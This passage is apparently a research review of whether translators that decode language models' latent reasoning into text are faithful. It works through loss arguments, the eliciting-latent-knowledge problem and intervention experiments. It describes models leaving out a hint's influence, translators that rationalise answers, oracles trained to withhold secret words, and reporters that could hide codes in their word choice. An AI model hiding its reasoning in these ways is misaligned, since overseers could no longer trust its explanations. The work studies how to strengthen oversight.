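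The circularity in these systems is therefore different from the one that the evidence on unfaithful written reasoning would suggest. A translator trained on GPT-4's solutions does not inherit the reasoner's tendency to omit a hint, because the labels contain nothing about the reasoner. It may still omit the hint, because equation-only labels have no place for a remark such as "the user suggested 1020". Researchers chose this format to train a better reasoner, since, as Ferreira and colleagues note, keeping the surrounding words lowers accuracy. A translator trained on the same labels learns the same narrow vocabulary.

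Dataset labels may look better on arithmetic than they would on other tasks. A word problem usually has only a few sensible solutions, so GPT-4's intermediate results will often match a small model's. CODI's vocabulary projections agreed with the reference solution in most cases, although nobody had trained a decoder to produce that agreement. Questions about everyday knowledge allow much more varied reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues point out that several lines of reasoning can plausibly support the same answer, and a dataset that supplies only one of them cannot show which one the model used. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fact in a model, so they know the right label in advance, but none of the three systems uses this method.

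### Agreement with the answer

Of the three groups, only Zhao and colleagues offer a measure of faithfulness itself. For held-out image questions, they had GPT-4o score from 0 to 1 how well the decoded text aligned with the model's final answer. For the single-stage version of SELR, the average score was 0.49 when the model's answer was correct and 0.26 when it was wrong. The version with the widest gap scored 0.53 and 0.24. They take the gap as a sign that the decoded text reflects genuine reasoning rather than a generic explanation produced after the fact.

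Agreement with the model's answer is a poor test of whether a translation describes the reasoning that produced it, because a rationalisation agrees with the answer too. A translator that learned to write a convincing argument for whatever answer the model was about to give would score very well.

A decoder that ignored how the model reached its answer could also produce the gap between correct and wrong answers. If it wrote a correct solution half the time, its text would agree with the model's correct answers about half the time, for a score of about 0.5. It would score much lower on wrong answers, because a correct solution would always disagree with them and an incorrect one would agree only if it contained the same mistake. This is close to what Zhao and colleagues found. Their labels were good solutions, so their training might be expected to produce this kind of decoder.

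If the model reached a wrong answer through faulty reasoning, a faithful translation would describe that reasoning and lead to the same wrong answer, so agreement should stay high. The low score on wrong answers is therefore evidence against faithfulness, but only mild evidence, because the model might have reasoned correctly in its latent states and made a mistake when writing the answer. GPT-4o might also give a lower score to a translation with bad logic, even if it reaches the same answer as the model.

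Zhao and colleagues give an example of such a mismatch. Tom sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 p.m. and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the model is asked how long the return takes. The decoded text gives the correct steps, 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 / 6 = 5, but the model answered 2. The latent states may have contained the correct steps and the model failed to use them, or they may have contained only the numbers in the problem and the model solved the problem while decoding. In both cases, an overseer reading the text would not know where the 2 came from.

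Zhao and colleagues present this as a case of unfaithful decoding. They write that "self-explainable" should mean that the latent states can be decoded and that the result carries some signal of faithfulness, with no guarantee of full transparency. The evidence supports this cautious claim but not the lay summary of *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* on the conference website, which describes the explanations as a window into how the model "actually reached its conclusion".

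### What shared weights can guarantee

Zhao and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect faithful text from SELR. The same weights both reason and explain, which in their view inherently aligns the explanation with the computation. In Heima, one model reasons and others explain, so the explanation could diverge from the reasoning.

Vectors mean different things to different models, so a model can probably read its own more easily than another model's. Wei and colleagues saw an effect of this sort when they paired their 1-billion-parameter Llama reasoner with decoders of several sizes. A decoder of the same size raised the reasoner's accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but decoders with 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%. They suggest that the smaller decoder, which came from the same original model as the reasoner, represented information in a more compatible way.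 These figures don't measure how faithfully the decoder described the reasoner's reasoning.

Ordinary written reasoning is the clearest counterexample to the stronger claim. The same weights produce a model's chain of thought and its answer, yet models regularly follow a hint without mentioning it. Shared weights also need not repeat the same computation. SELR decodes in a separate pass with a different prompt, and only the latent states connect that pass to the one that produced the answer. If the latent states leave something out, the model has to fill it in from what it learned in training, much as a separate decoder would.

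Comparing SELR with Heima cannot isolate the effect of sharing weights, because the two systems differ in too many ways. SELR's decoded captions scored 3.27 for similarity to the dataset's text, compared with 2.7 for Heima. On a set of visual mathematics problems, its agreement with the answer averaged 0.21, compared with 0.17. Zhao and colleagues credit the shared weights for both results. But SELR also trains its latent states to be decodable, which Heima does not, and that alone could explain the better captions. A better test would compare two jointly trained systems that use the same data and hide the question, one with a single set of weights and the other with a separate decoder that started as a copy of the reasoner.

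## Why the training loss rewards predicting the written reasoning

SIM-CoT, Heima and SELR arrange their weights differently, but all three train the translator with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the translator gave to the label. A translator gets the lowest loss by predicting what the labels' author would write for each latent state. If that author tends to omit something, the translator with the lowest loss will omit it too, even when the state records it perfectly.

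### The optimum of the loss

Let $z$ be the latent state or states that the translator receives, and $c$ the written reasoning that serves as the label. Write $p(c \mid z)$ for how often each text accompanies that state in the training data, and $q(c \mid z)$ for the probability the translator gives it. The average loss for a given state splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_c p(c \mid z) \log q(c \mid z) = H(p) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

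The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text is for someone who knows the state, and the translator cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the translator's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when

$$q(c \mid z) = p(c \mid z)$$

This result does not depend on what the reasoner did with $z$. Suppose that $z$ has a part $u$ that helps to predict the text and a part $v$ that adds no information about the text once $u$ is known. Then $p(c \mid u, v) = p(c \mid u)$, so a translator cannot lower its loss by reading $v$, even if $v$ decided the answer.

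### A hint behind 400 answers

Suppose a hint in the prompt changes a model's answers to 400 questions. The latent state fully records the hint's influence in every case, but the written reasoning mentions it in only 100, and nothing in the state indicates which 100. To simplify the arithmetic, we can treat the label as a choice between mentioning the hint and omitting it.

The best translator mentions the hint with probability 100/400, or 0.25. Using natural logarithms, which give the loss in units called nats, its average loss on that choice is

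$$-0.25 \ln 0.25 - 0.75 \ln 0.75 = 0.347 + 0.216 \approx 0.56$$

A faithful translator would report the hint in every case. If it does so with probability 0.99, its average loss is

$$-0.25 \ln 0.99 - 0.75 \ln 0.01 = 0.003 + 3.454 \approx 3.46$$

The faithful translator has about six times the loss, and nearly all of it comes from the 300 labels that omit the hint. Even a translator that mentions the hint only 1% of the time has a loss of 1.16, a third of the faithful translator's.

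People usually read one translation, and if the system always picks the likelier option, that translation will never mention the hint, even though only 75% of the labels omit it. This happens whenever fewer than half of the labels mention the hint. Some of the models Young tested mentioned hints more than half the time, so the likeliest text for those models would mention the hint.

The translator in this example has learned to detect the hint, and an overseer could recover it by sampling several translations instead of reading only the likeliest one. If each sample mentions the hint with probability 0.25, at least one of ten will mention it about 94% of the time. If the labels for unhinted questions never mention a hint, a single mention is good evidence that the question contained one.

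That option disappears if researchers first filter the training text to keep only clean solutions. Dropping the 100 labels that mention the hint leaves 300 that do not, so the best translator assigns zero probability to mentioning the hint.

| Probability of mentioning the hint | Loss on all 400 labels | Loss on the 300 clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.46 | 4.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.01 |

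More sampling will not help, because the translator with the lowest loss never mentions a hint, whether or not one was there. Replacing all 400 labels with equations from a dataset would have the same effect. Filtering out wrong answers, by contrast, would remove all 400 examples if the hint always pointed to a wrong answer. The loss would then favour neither reporting nor omitting the hint, and the translator's output for such a state would depend on how it generalises from other examples.

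A translator may also use information that it does not report. If the clean text supports the hinted option, a translator that detects the hint in the state can better predict which option the text will support. The training loss then rewards the translator for using the hint, but not for mentioning it.

*When activation oracles learn not to read* shows that a translator can suppress something it has read. It studies activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. The researchers fine-tuned five versions of Qwen3-8B to withhold one secret word each, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each version. All five oracles became worse at naming the word that their own model withheld, though they could still read other words. A probe could recover the missing word from inside the oracle, and undoing some of the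 changes that training had made to the oracle's middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. But each oracle was built on a model that already withheld the word, so it may have inherited the suppression instead of learning it from its labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cross-entropy caused the suppression.

### Writing the usual solution

With dataset labels, even the steps that a translator does report may not come from the reasoner. GPT-4 never saw the reasoner's latent states when it wrote the arithmetic solutions, so on a question outside the training set, the state can help to predict the label only by revealing something about the question $x$:

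$$p(c \mid z) = \sum_x p(x \mid z)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(x \mid z)$ is the probability that state $z$ came from question $x$, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the label writer would write solution $c$ to that question. A system would produce the best possible output by working out the question from the state and then writing the usual solution to it. The same equation holds if the labels come from a separate run in which the reasoner answers in words, because the two runs share only the question.

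This is a case of text inversion. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives the example of a model that is about to change its approach to a problem. If the preceding text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle describes the model as uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have detected the uncertainty, or it may only have recovered the nearby words. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* points out a related problem, which is that the oracle is a capable language model and can sometimes answer from its own knowledge without using the vectors.

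The equation describes the best output but not how a translator produces it. For Carmen's crosswords and sudokus, a translator might find 30 and 40 in the latent states and report them, or it might find 3, 10, 8 and 5 and do the multiplication itself. Both methods give the same text, and both are right if the reasoner worked in the usual way. If the reasoner made a mistake or took a shortcut, only a translator that reads the intermediate results can reveal it, but doing so does not lower the loss with these labels.

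### Direct translators and human simulators

Alignment researchers studied a closely related problem before anyone built these translators. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. If a thief is going to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor must represent this somewhere to forecast the video correctly, but a person watching the video would see only a diamond. The researchers want to train a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. As labels, they use people's answers in cases simple enough for people to be confident.

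A reporter could get these answers right in two ways. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, so in the case of the thief its answer is that the diamond is gone. A human simulator extracts the predicted video and infers what a person watching it would believe, so its answer is that the diamond is safe. The two have the same loss if every training label is correct, but the human simulator has a lower loss if people make systematic mistakes in the labels, because it copies those mistakes.

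Similarly, a translator of latent reasoning can either translate the reasoning directly or simulate the writer of the chain-of-thought, who corresponds to the person watching the video. In the hint example, the direct translator has a loss of 3.46, and the one that simulates the writer has a loss of 0.56.

Translators of latent reasoning are worse placed than the reporter in the vault. Christiano and colleagues could label only cases that people understand, and they chose questions about plain physical facts. With latent states, people can't confirm the labels even for easy questions. Christiano and colleagues also expect label errors to be manageable and focus mostly on what happens when the labels are perfect. They reckon that a reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, provided that training otherwise favours the direct translator, whereas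 300 of the 400 labels in the hint example are misleading.

One proposed remedy is a loss that penalises an answer only when a judge finds it clearly worse than an alternative. The faithful translator would no longer be penalised for mentioning the hint when a label left it out, as long as the judge did not count the mention as a mistake. But a translator that omitted the hint would also avoid a penalty, unless the judge had other evidence that the hint had mattered.

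### What the theoretical replies add

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into two theorems. Both concern "robustly capable" systems, meaning systems whose answers score as well as possible however conditions change. In the first theorem, if the evaluator who supplies the feedback makes mistakes during training in a pattern that the system can learn, every robustly capable system simulates the evaluator. The second theorem covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If training does not favor some robustly capable systems over others, it may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

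Omissions in written reasoning can easily follow such a pattern. Suppose that 200 of the 400 hints were remarks by the user, of which the text mentioned 90, and the other 200 were notes in a file, of which it mentioned 10. The total is still 100. A translator that can tell the two kinds of hint apart will mention the user's remarks with probability 0.45 and the notes with probability 0.05, which lowers its average loss from 0.56 to 0.44. Training therefore rewards the translator for learning which influences the author tends to leave out.

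The theorems are narrower than the paper's title suggests. A small translator with limited training data is not robustly capable, so the first theorem does not strictly apply to it. The second theorem rules out only certainty, and it applies only to training that does not favour any equally capable system over another. Real training does favour some solutions. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world using the same variables. That assumption is doubtful for latent states, which may have no exact equivalent in words, and dropping it would probably make the problem harder.

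Other replies propose training signals meant to favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals submitted to a contest. Some rewarded the reporter when its answers varied with the predictor's state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers and picks a different believable story each time. A translator's output may therefore change with the latent state and still be made up. Other proposals rewarded reports that helped a second model guess the predictor's internal state. A reporter could exploit this by hiding a code in its choice of words, and the center considered ways to make that harder.

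*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight behind each label was, then asking it at deployment to answer as if the oversight were ideal. If $r$ is the quality of the oversight, the optimum becomes $p(c \mid z, r)$. This could help a translator if some labels were known to be more reliable than others and the differences between poor and good labels showed what even better labels would contain. But the loss constrains the model only at values of $r$ that appear in training, so its answer for ideal oversight is an extrapolation.

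### When reading the state is the simpler rule

All these arguments concern which translator has the lowest loss, and training does not always find it. A comment on *Article review: Discovering latent knowledge* argues that a reward reinforces particular computations inside the network and does not simply select the policy that would score best. The comment is about reinforcement learning, and the objection seems weaker for cross-entropy, which compares the translator's probabilities directly with the labels. The frequency of a certain kind of remark is also among the easier things for a language model to learn. But where the labels do not distinguish between reading the state and simulating the author, the lowest loss does not determine which one the translator learns.

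*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* expresses the hope that answering honestly is a natural rule for a model to learn, because there may be a simple way to translate what it represents into language. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this rule could be simpler than simulating a human, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones. Their counterexample is a predictor so large, and so unlike human thought, that converting its concepts is more complicated than modeling a person.

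Whether a translator of latent reasoning can read the state more easily than it can simulate the author probably depends on the task. Arithmetic results seem easy to read, since CODI's output layer recovers most of them with no extra training. Copying a result such as 30 from the state could well be simpler than recovering the question and solving it. But simulating the author is also easy, because the translator usually starts as a language model that has already learned how people write solutions. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar shortcut, in which the reporter reuses what the predictor has already learned about people. Simulation is probably easier on questions about everyday knowledge, where a state may be hard to put into words and a sensible explanation is easy to write.

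If the translator learns to read the state, it might continue to do so where written text would mislead. An appendix to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a condition for such generalisation. Assuming a linear relation between the features involved, feedback from people who correctly understand only some cases determines the rest if the cases they understand are varied enough. For example, suppose the translator multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. Accurate labels for enough independent states determine the whole matrix. If the labelled states never vary in the direction that records a hint, the data do not determine how the translator will treat that direction. If they do vary in that direction but the labels never mention the hint, the translator learns to ignore it.

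Leaving hint-driven examples out of the training set may therefore be better than including them with labels that omit the hint. If a translator trained without them learns to read other facts from the state, that ability might generalize to hints.

Some evidence suggests that reading can extend this far. *Activation Oracles* found that oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that a model had acquired in fine-tuning, even though these did not appear in the input text. The oracles had never been trained on vectors from a fine-tuned model. But much of their training used tasks with checkable answers, such as identifying nearby words or extracting the instructions a model had received. The result therefore supports the hope that reading can extend this far when the training labels are accurate, but supports it less when the labels come from a chain of thought.

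Christiano and colleagues also suggest training several reporters in different ways and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. This precaution does not require knowing which rule each reporter has learned. For latent reasoning, if any translator mentioned a hint, that would count as a warning even if the others gave solutions that didn't mention one. This works only if at least one translator reports hints, so it would fail if all of them were trained on equations.

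### Building the state out of the text

Joint training, as in SIM-CoT and SELR, changes the argument because the entropy $H(p)$ is no longer fixed. The reasoner can lower it by storing more of the written solution in $z$. A translation that reads "3 × 10 = 30" may then correctly describe the state because training put that step in $z$.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument for looped models. The usual language-modelling loss trains the hidden state after each loop, so the paper concludes that decoding that state with the output layer gives "a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents". This training makes the decoded words a good guide to what the model would say if it stopped there, but they may leave out parts of the state that will affect later loops. The paper's definition of faithfulness also requires that changing the intermediate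 reasoning change the answer, which has to be tested by experiment.

A translation can describe the state correctly and still mislead, because the reasoner may store a clean solution for the translator but base its answer on a hint elsewhere in the same vectors. The translation explains the answer only if the reasoner computes the answer from the stored solution and no unreported part of the state can change the result.

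Joint training also cannot supply information that the labels lack. On a new question, the reasoner has only the prompt, so its latent states cannot predict the label better than the prompt does. If the labels contain nothing about the reasoner's shortcuts or mistakes, making the states match the labels more closely will not add that information.

### Hiding the question

The remaining option is to withhold the question from the translator, as Zhao and colleagues do with SELR, but the latent states may still encode it. A researcher who worked on activation oracles says in a comment on *Activation oracles* that recovering a text is trivial for an oracle that can see it, but is a difficult and useful training task when the oracle has only the vectors. An oracle trained that way gets better at recovering hidden text, and a translator of latent reasoning could use the same skill to recover the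 question from the latent states.

Hiding the question would therefore limit guessing only if the states carried the reasoning without enough of the question to solve it again. The two are hard to separate, since a state that holds 3 × 10 = 30 already contains two of the numbers in Carmen's problem. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still answer questions but no longer revealed what a person would believe. The center replied that the compressor could itself simulate a person and store only that person's conclusions. With latent reasoning, a compressor trained to preserve the written steps could likewise solve the problem in the usual way and pass on its solution, which the translator would then faithfully report.

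Researchers could check how much of the question remains in the latent states by training a separate model to recover it from them. If that model succeeds, the translator could recover the question too, so hiding the prompt has not ruled out text inversion. Failure would be more encouraging but not conclusive, because a few numbers and a general idea of the topic may be enough to write a plausible solution.

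## Whether the answer depends on the states being translated

A translator could read a latent state perfectly and still give a misleading account of the answer, because the model may not have used that state to reach it. In Coconut and CODI, the probability of the answer, $p(y \mid x, z)$, depends on the question $x$ as well as the latent states $z$, so the model can draw on the question while it writes its answer and doesn't have to rely on the states. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) points out that the output can therefore look plausible even when the states have lost part of the problem.

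### Decodable and used

Information is decodable from a state if some method can recover it from that state. The answer depends on the information if changing it in the state, without changing the question, would change the answer. In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, the number 30 is decodable because a reader can find it in the second latent state. If the model uses it to work out 30 + 40 = 70, replacing the 30 with 50 should change the answer to 90. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite an experiment in which Cywiński and colleagues altered CODI's states and found that the model needed such intermediate results.

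*CALR* (2026), which concerns visual latent reasoning, requires in its definition that the answer rely on the latent states and that a decoder given only those states recover a valid derivation. A good translation is evidence that the derivation can be recovered, but not that the answer relies on the states.

### Answers that do not need the latent states

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, each with six latent states. They used the GSM8k arithmetic problems and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles list made-up facts such as "every bompus is a wumpus" and ask which category something belongs to.

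They stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five of its six states and recorded when the answer settled on the one the model gave with all six. On the logic puzzles, this took at most 4% of the latent states on average, and often none. Models that reasoned in words needed 47–98% of their steps. On arithmetic, the latent models needed 22.5–69% of their states.

These results conflict with Hao and colleagues' earlier suggestion that Coconut's latent states explore several branches of a ProsQA puzzle at once. They based this on vocabulary projection, which showed several candidates in the first latent state. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top candidate in that state was already the model's final answer.

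The latent models' high scores on these puzzles seem to come from their training. GPT-2 solved 76.0% of ProsQA when trained only on questions and answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained a version that could answer immediately, reason in words or use Coconut's latent states. It solved 94.2% whether it used latent states or answered immediately. Training on written solutions had apparently taught it to solve the puzzles without writing them out, although this version also trained for longer.

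PrOntoQA has a simple shortcut. When something belongs to two categories, the correct one to follow is the one that itself belongs to more categories in the puzzle. The puzzle also mentions that category more often, so a model could find it by counting mentions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not show that their models did this.

### Reference solutions in the arithmetic states

On arithmetic, where the states affected the answers, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the states for complete reference solutions. They took the ten top-scoring tokens at each position and required the inputs to every step to appear before its result. When they accepted alternative solutions and let inputs come from the question, they found a full solution for 93% of the correct answers from GPT-2 trained with Coconut, and for 65–71% from the other three models. When every input had to appear in the states, the rates fell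 to 65% for the Coconut-trained GPT-2 and 8–17% for the others, whose states held mostly intermediate results.

Even the best match among five solutions borrowed from other problems appeared only 2–8% of the time, so the search was not simply finding numbers everywhere. Longer solutions were harder to find. For GPT-2 with Coconut training, the rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems.

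Reference solutions also appeared in 24–36% of the cases when the models answered wrongly. In one problem, Bailey receives \$5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with \$100, and the task is to find her starting amount. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. The model answered 140, as if it had added the 40. Both 60 and 140 appeared in its lists, with 140 ranked higher. A translator trained on reference solutions might report the subtraction, and the state would contain 60, but the subtraction would not explain why the model answered 140.

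### Checking a step with altered questions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also devised a way to recover steps without a reference solution or a trained translator. It takes the highest-scoring whole number at a latent position as the result of a step, then lists the sums that could produce it from numbers in the question or nearby states. To choose between them, it changes a number in the question and checks whether the result changes as it should under each sum.

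In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded, and the model has to find the total. The top number in the third latent state is 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | Prediction of 5 + 22 − 10 | Prediction of 22 − 5 | Number in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
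| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three changes. The method then finds 22 + 17 = 39 in the fifth state and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. Finally, it works backwards from the answer to assemble the full solution.

They applied this to 460 problems with suitable numbers. For Coconut-trained GPT-2, they verified a full solution behind 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. For Coconut-trained Llama, the rate was up to 49 points lower than for GPT-2, so the larger model's steps were harder to recover. With CODI training, the two models' rates differed by at most 8 points.

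The altered questions are good evidence that the third state holds the result of 22 − 5, since without them 17 could be there for many reasons. They would be weaker evidence if a trained translator read the states, because it could recover the altered question from them and solve it again.

But changing the question can change the answer either through the latent states or directly, so the method does not show which route the model used. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and call the recovered steps a plausible hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. They conclude that current latent reasoning models largely encode interpretable processes. That fairly describes small models doing arithmetic, but they warn that this interpretability may result from training on worked solutions and may not hold for models that learn latent reasoning in other ways.

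### How the dependence changes during training

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) followed models through training to see when their answers stopped depending on the reasoning. They changed one fact in each of 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the other option became correct. For example, if Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, then Tom is a zhorpus. Changing the last fact to "every wumpus is a felpus" makes him a felpus. They used a search program to confirm that each edit changed the correct answer.

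They call their main measure counterfactual responsiveness. If $A$ is the correct answer to the original puzzle $x$, and $B$ the correct answer to the edited puzzle $x'$, it is

$$\text{CFR} = \Pr(\hat{y}(x') = B \mid \hat{y}(x) = A)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. In words, it is the share of originally correct answers that change as they should.

As GPT-2 with Coconut training learned to work with two and then three latent states, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% but its responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. At the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, responsiveness was 16.6%, compared with 72.5% for a model that reasoned in words. CODI's responsiveness was very low from the start and reached only 3.8%. Late in training, the Coconut model was 96.8% accurate after edits that left the answer unchanged but 20.9% accurate after edits that changed it, so editing alone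 does not explain the errors.

Jin and colleagues also replaced the latent states themselves with zeros, with the average state for that position, or with random noise of the same magnitude. For Coconut on ProsQA, noise changed 13.9% of answers early in training and none by the end. They then swapped latent states between the original and edited puzzles, which have opposite answers, and only 2 of 2,430 answers changed. Even if the swapped-in states encoded a chain of facts leading to felpus, the model would almost always have kept its original answer of zhorpus.

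The effect of replacing a latent state can depend on what replaces it. For Llama with CODI training, replacing states with zeros changed 36.9% of answers at the end of training, while noise changed 1.4% and averages changed 0.4%. A vector of zeros may disrupt the model even if the original state held nothing useful, because the model normally receives nothing like it.

The decline did not happen on every task. When Jin and colleagues trained Coconut to choose between two answers to GSM8k problems, the share of answers that noise changed fell from 31.6% to 10.1% over training. When the model had to write the number, the share rose from 64.1% to 87.4%. Two answer options may allow shortcuts that an open question does not, but the models were trained separately, and the wrong options may also have contributed. On the two-option version, Coconut was more accurate than written reasoning (86.8%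 versus 82.8%), even though its answers depended less on its latent states after training.

### Readable patterns without latent feedback

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) asked whether the patterns people find in latent states are specific to latent reasoning. They trained a comparison model on Coconut's schedule but replaced the latent states with learned placeholder tokens, so the model never fed a hidden state back as input. On ProsQA, it showed the same apparent search pattern as Coconut. On arithmetic, vocabulary projection found correct intermediate results more often overall in the comparison model than in CODI, although the comparison model solved 26.4% of the problems and CODI solved 41.8%.

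So a readable intermediate result is not evidence that feeding states back produced it. The comparison also doesn't show that Coconut doesn't use such results, since the placeholder model may use its own intermediate results. Removing the placeholders cut that model's accuracy on arithmetic by 5 points.

The three groups' direct tests give a consistent picture for GPT-2:

| Test | ProsQA logic puzzles | Open-ended GSM8k arithmetic |
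|---|---|---|
| Coconut's accuracy with and without latent states (Aswal and colleagues) | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| CODI's accuracy with and without latent states (Aswal and colleagues) | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Change in Coconut's accuracy with average states (Dilgren and Wiegreffe) | 0.0 points | −26.0 points |
| Change in CODI's accuracy with average states (Dilgren and Wiegreffe) | +0.2 points | −31.5 points |
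| Coconut's answers that noise changed, end of training (Jin and colleagues) | 0.0% | 87.4% |

Removing the states tests whether the model needs them, which is slightly different from whether they influenced the answer. Aswal and colleagues trained one version of Coconut in which some examples came from other stages of the schedule. Its accuracy on arithmetic rose from 30.8% to 39.1% without its latent states. To see whether those states had any influence when present, they ran the model on one question, then on another with a different answer, and put hidden states from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the original output:

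$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Each KL term measures how far an output is from the original, so a score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Restoring all the latent positions together had a strong effect on arithmetic, even in the version that did better without them, but no effect on ProsQA.

Even on ProsQA, greatly amplifying the most sensitive directions in Coconut's states changed more answers than amplifying random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that latent states are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". They measured the influence of whole states or directions within them, but did not change a decoded step and check whether the answer changed accordingly, so their results do not show whether the model used any particular equation.

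The latent states may also contain only part of the computation behind an answer. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested CODI on calculations in which each step depends on the one before. With two or three steps, all the intermediate results appeared in the latent states, but the last input reached the answer by a nearly direct route, and the model combined it with those results only when latent reasoning ended. An accurate translation of the states could therefore leave out the final step.

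### Correct information and an unrelated explanation

A model may also write an explanation that does not match its own hidden states. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, studied this in models that reason in words. They trained small language models to explain a piece of code and then give facts about it, such as its running time. A separate program supplied the correct facts. A linear classifier learned to predict them from the hidden states over the explanation, and the same loss trained those states to make them predictable:

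$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}} L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{cons}} L_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term trains the model's text, the second trains the facts it states, and the third trains the match between the hidden states and the program's output.

The classifier recovered the facts 98.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% without the third term. But given a selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, the model output that running time correctly while its explanation described the code as adding up a list in a single pass. Across the examples reviewed, its explanations gave the right running time about 18% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Increasing $\lambda_{\text{cons}}$ from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the text.

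Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately paired the code with mismatched explanations in training, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary explanations go wrong. It does show what can happen when a translator's labels are unfaithful. The states held the correct information, but the model wrote something else because the text loss rewarded it.

Making information decodable can sometimes coincide with making it affect the model's output. In a simpler artificial task, replacing the hidden states over the explanation with those from another example changed the model's stated fact in 73–89% of cases for models trained with the third term, and in 31% for a model trained without it.

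### The causal claim for looped models

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* claims that the sequence of hidden states in a looped model is the causal path to the answer. The design guarantees this in one sense, because every route from the question to the answer passes through the loops. Each loop starts from the hidden states that the previous loop produced, and the output layer uses the last of them. But the guarantee applies to all the hidden states at all positions taken together, while a decoded word or phrase captures only a small part of one state, and that part may have had no effect on the answer.

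The paper's standard for faithfulness requires changing the intermediate reasoning, but the researchers write that they could not do this with latent reasoning. Instead, they looked at how the model's answers changed from loop to loop. The model judged whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. The second loop's answer matched the third's in 55.1% of cases and the fourth's in 36.1%. Probes on one loop's final state also did not reliably predict the next loop's answer.

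These results are good evidence that later loops do more than confirm an answer the model has already reached, but weaker evidence about why the answer changes. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would agree half the time, so 36.1% agreement could mean that the second loop leans towards one answer and the fourth towards the other, regardless of the question. The low agreement also means that words decoded from the second loop would often point to a different answer from the model's final one.

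A memory-saving experiment in the same paper comes closer to an intervention. As the model writes, it normally stores vectors from all four loops for later tokens to use. Keeping only the last loop's vectors barely affected its GSM8k score of 78.9%, while keeping only the first loop's cut it to 18.7%. Later tokens evidently need what the last loop produces but hardly need separate access to the earlier loops. Since the experiment did not change any decoded content, it cannot show whether the decoded words explain the answer. The replacement tests that Jin's and Aswal's groups ran on Coconut and CODI could presumably be adapted to looped models.

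### When a fluent translation explains least

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's ProsQA results suggest that written solutions can teach a model to go straight from the question to the answer. Jin and colleagues traced part of the change to the point when latent states replace written steps. They kept Coconut at two latent states for six extra rounds of training, and its responsiveness held steady. It fell as soon as they replaced the third step.

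Once a model has such a shortcut, a fluent translation of its latent states may become easier to produce. In joint training like SIM-CoT's, the reasoner can encode the written solution in its states with little harm to its answers, because it no longer needs those states to reach them. With a frozen reasoner, a translator that is given the question can write the usual solution from the question alone. The shortcut will usually give the same answer as that solution, so the translation will match both the label and the model's answer, even though the model never followed those steps.

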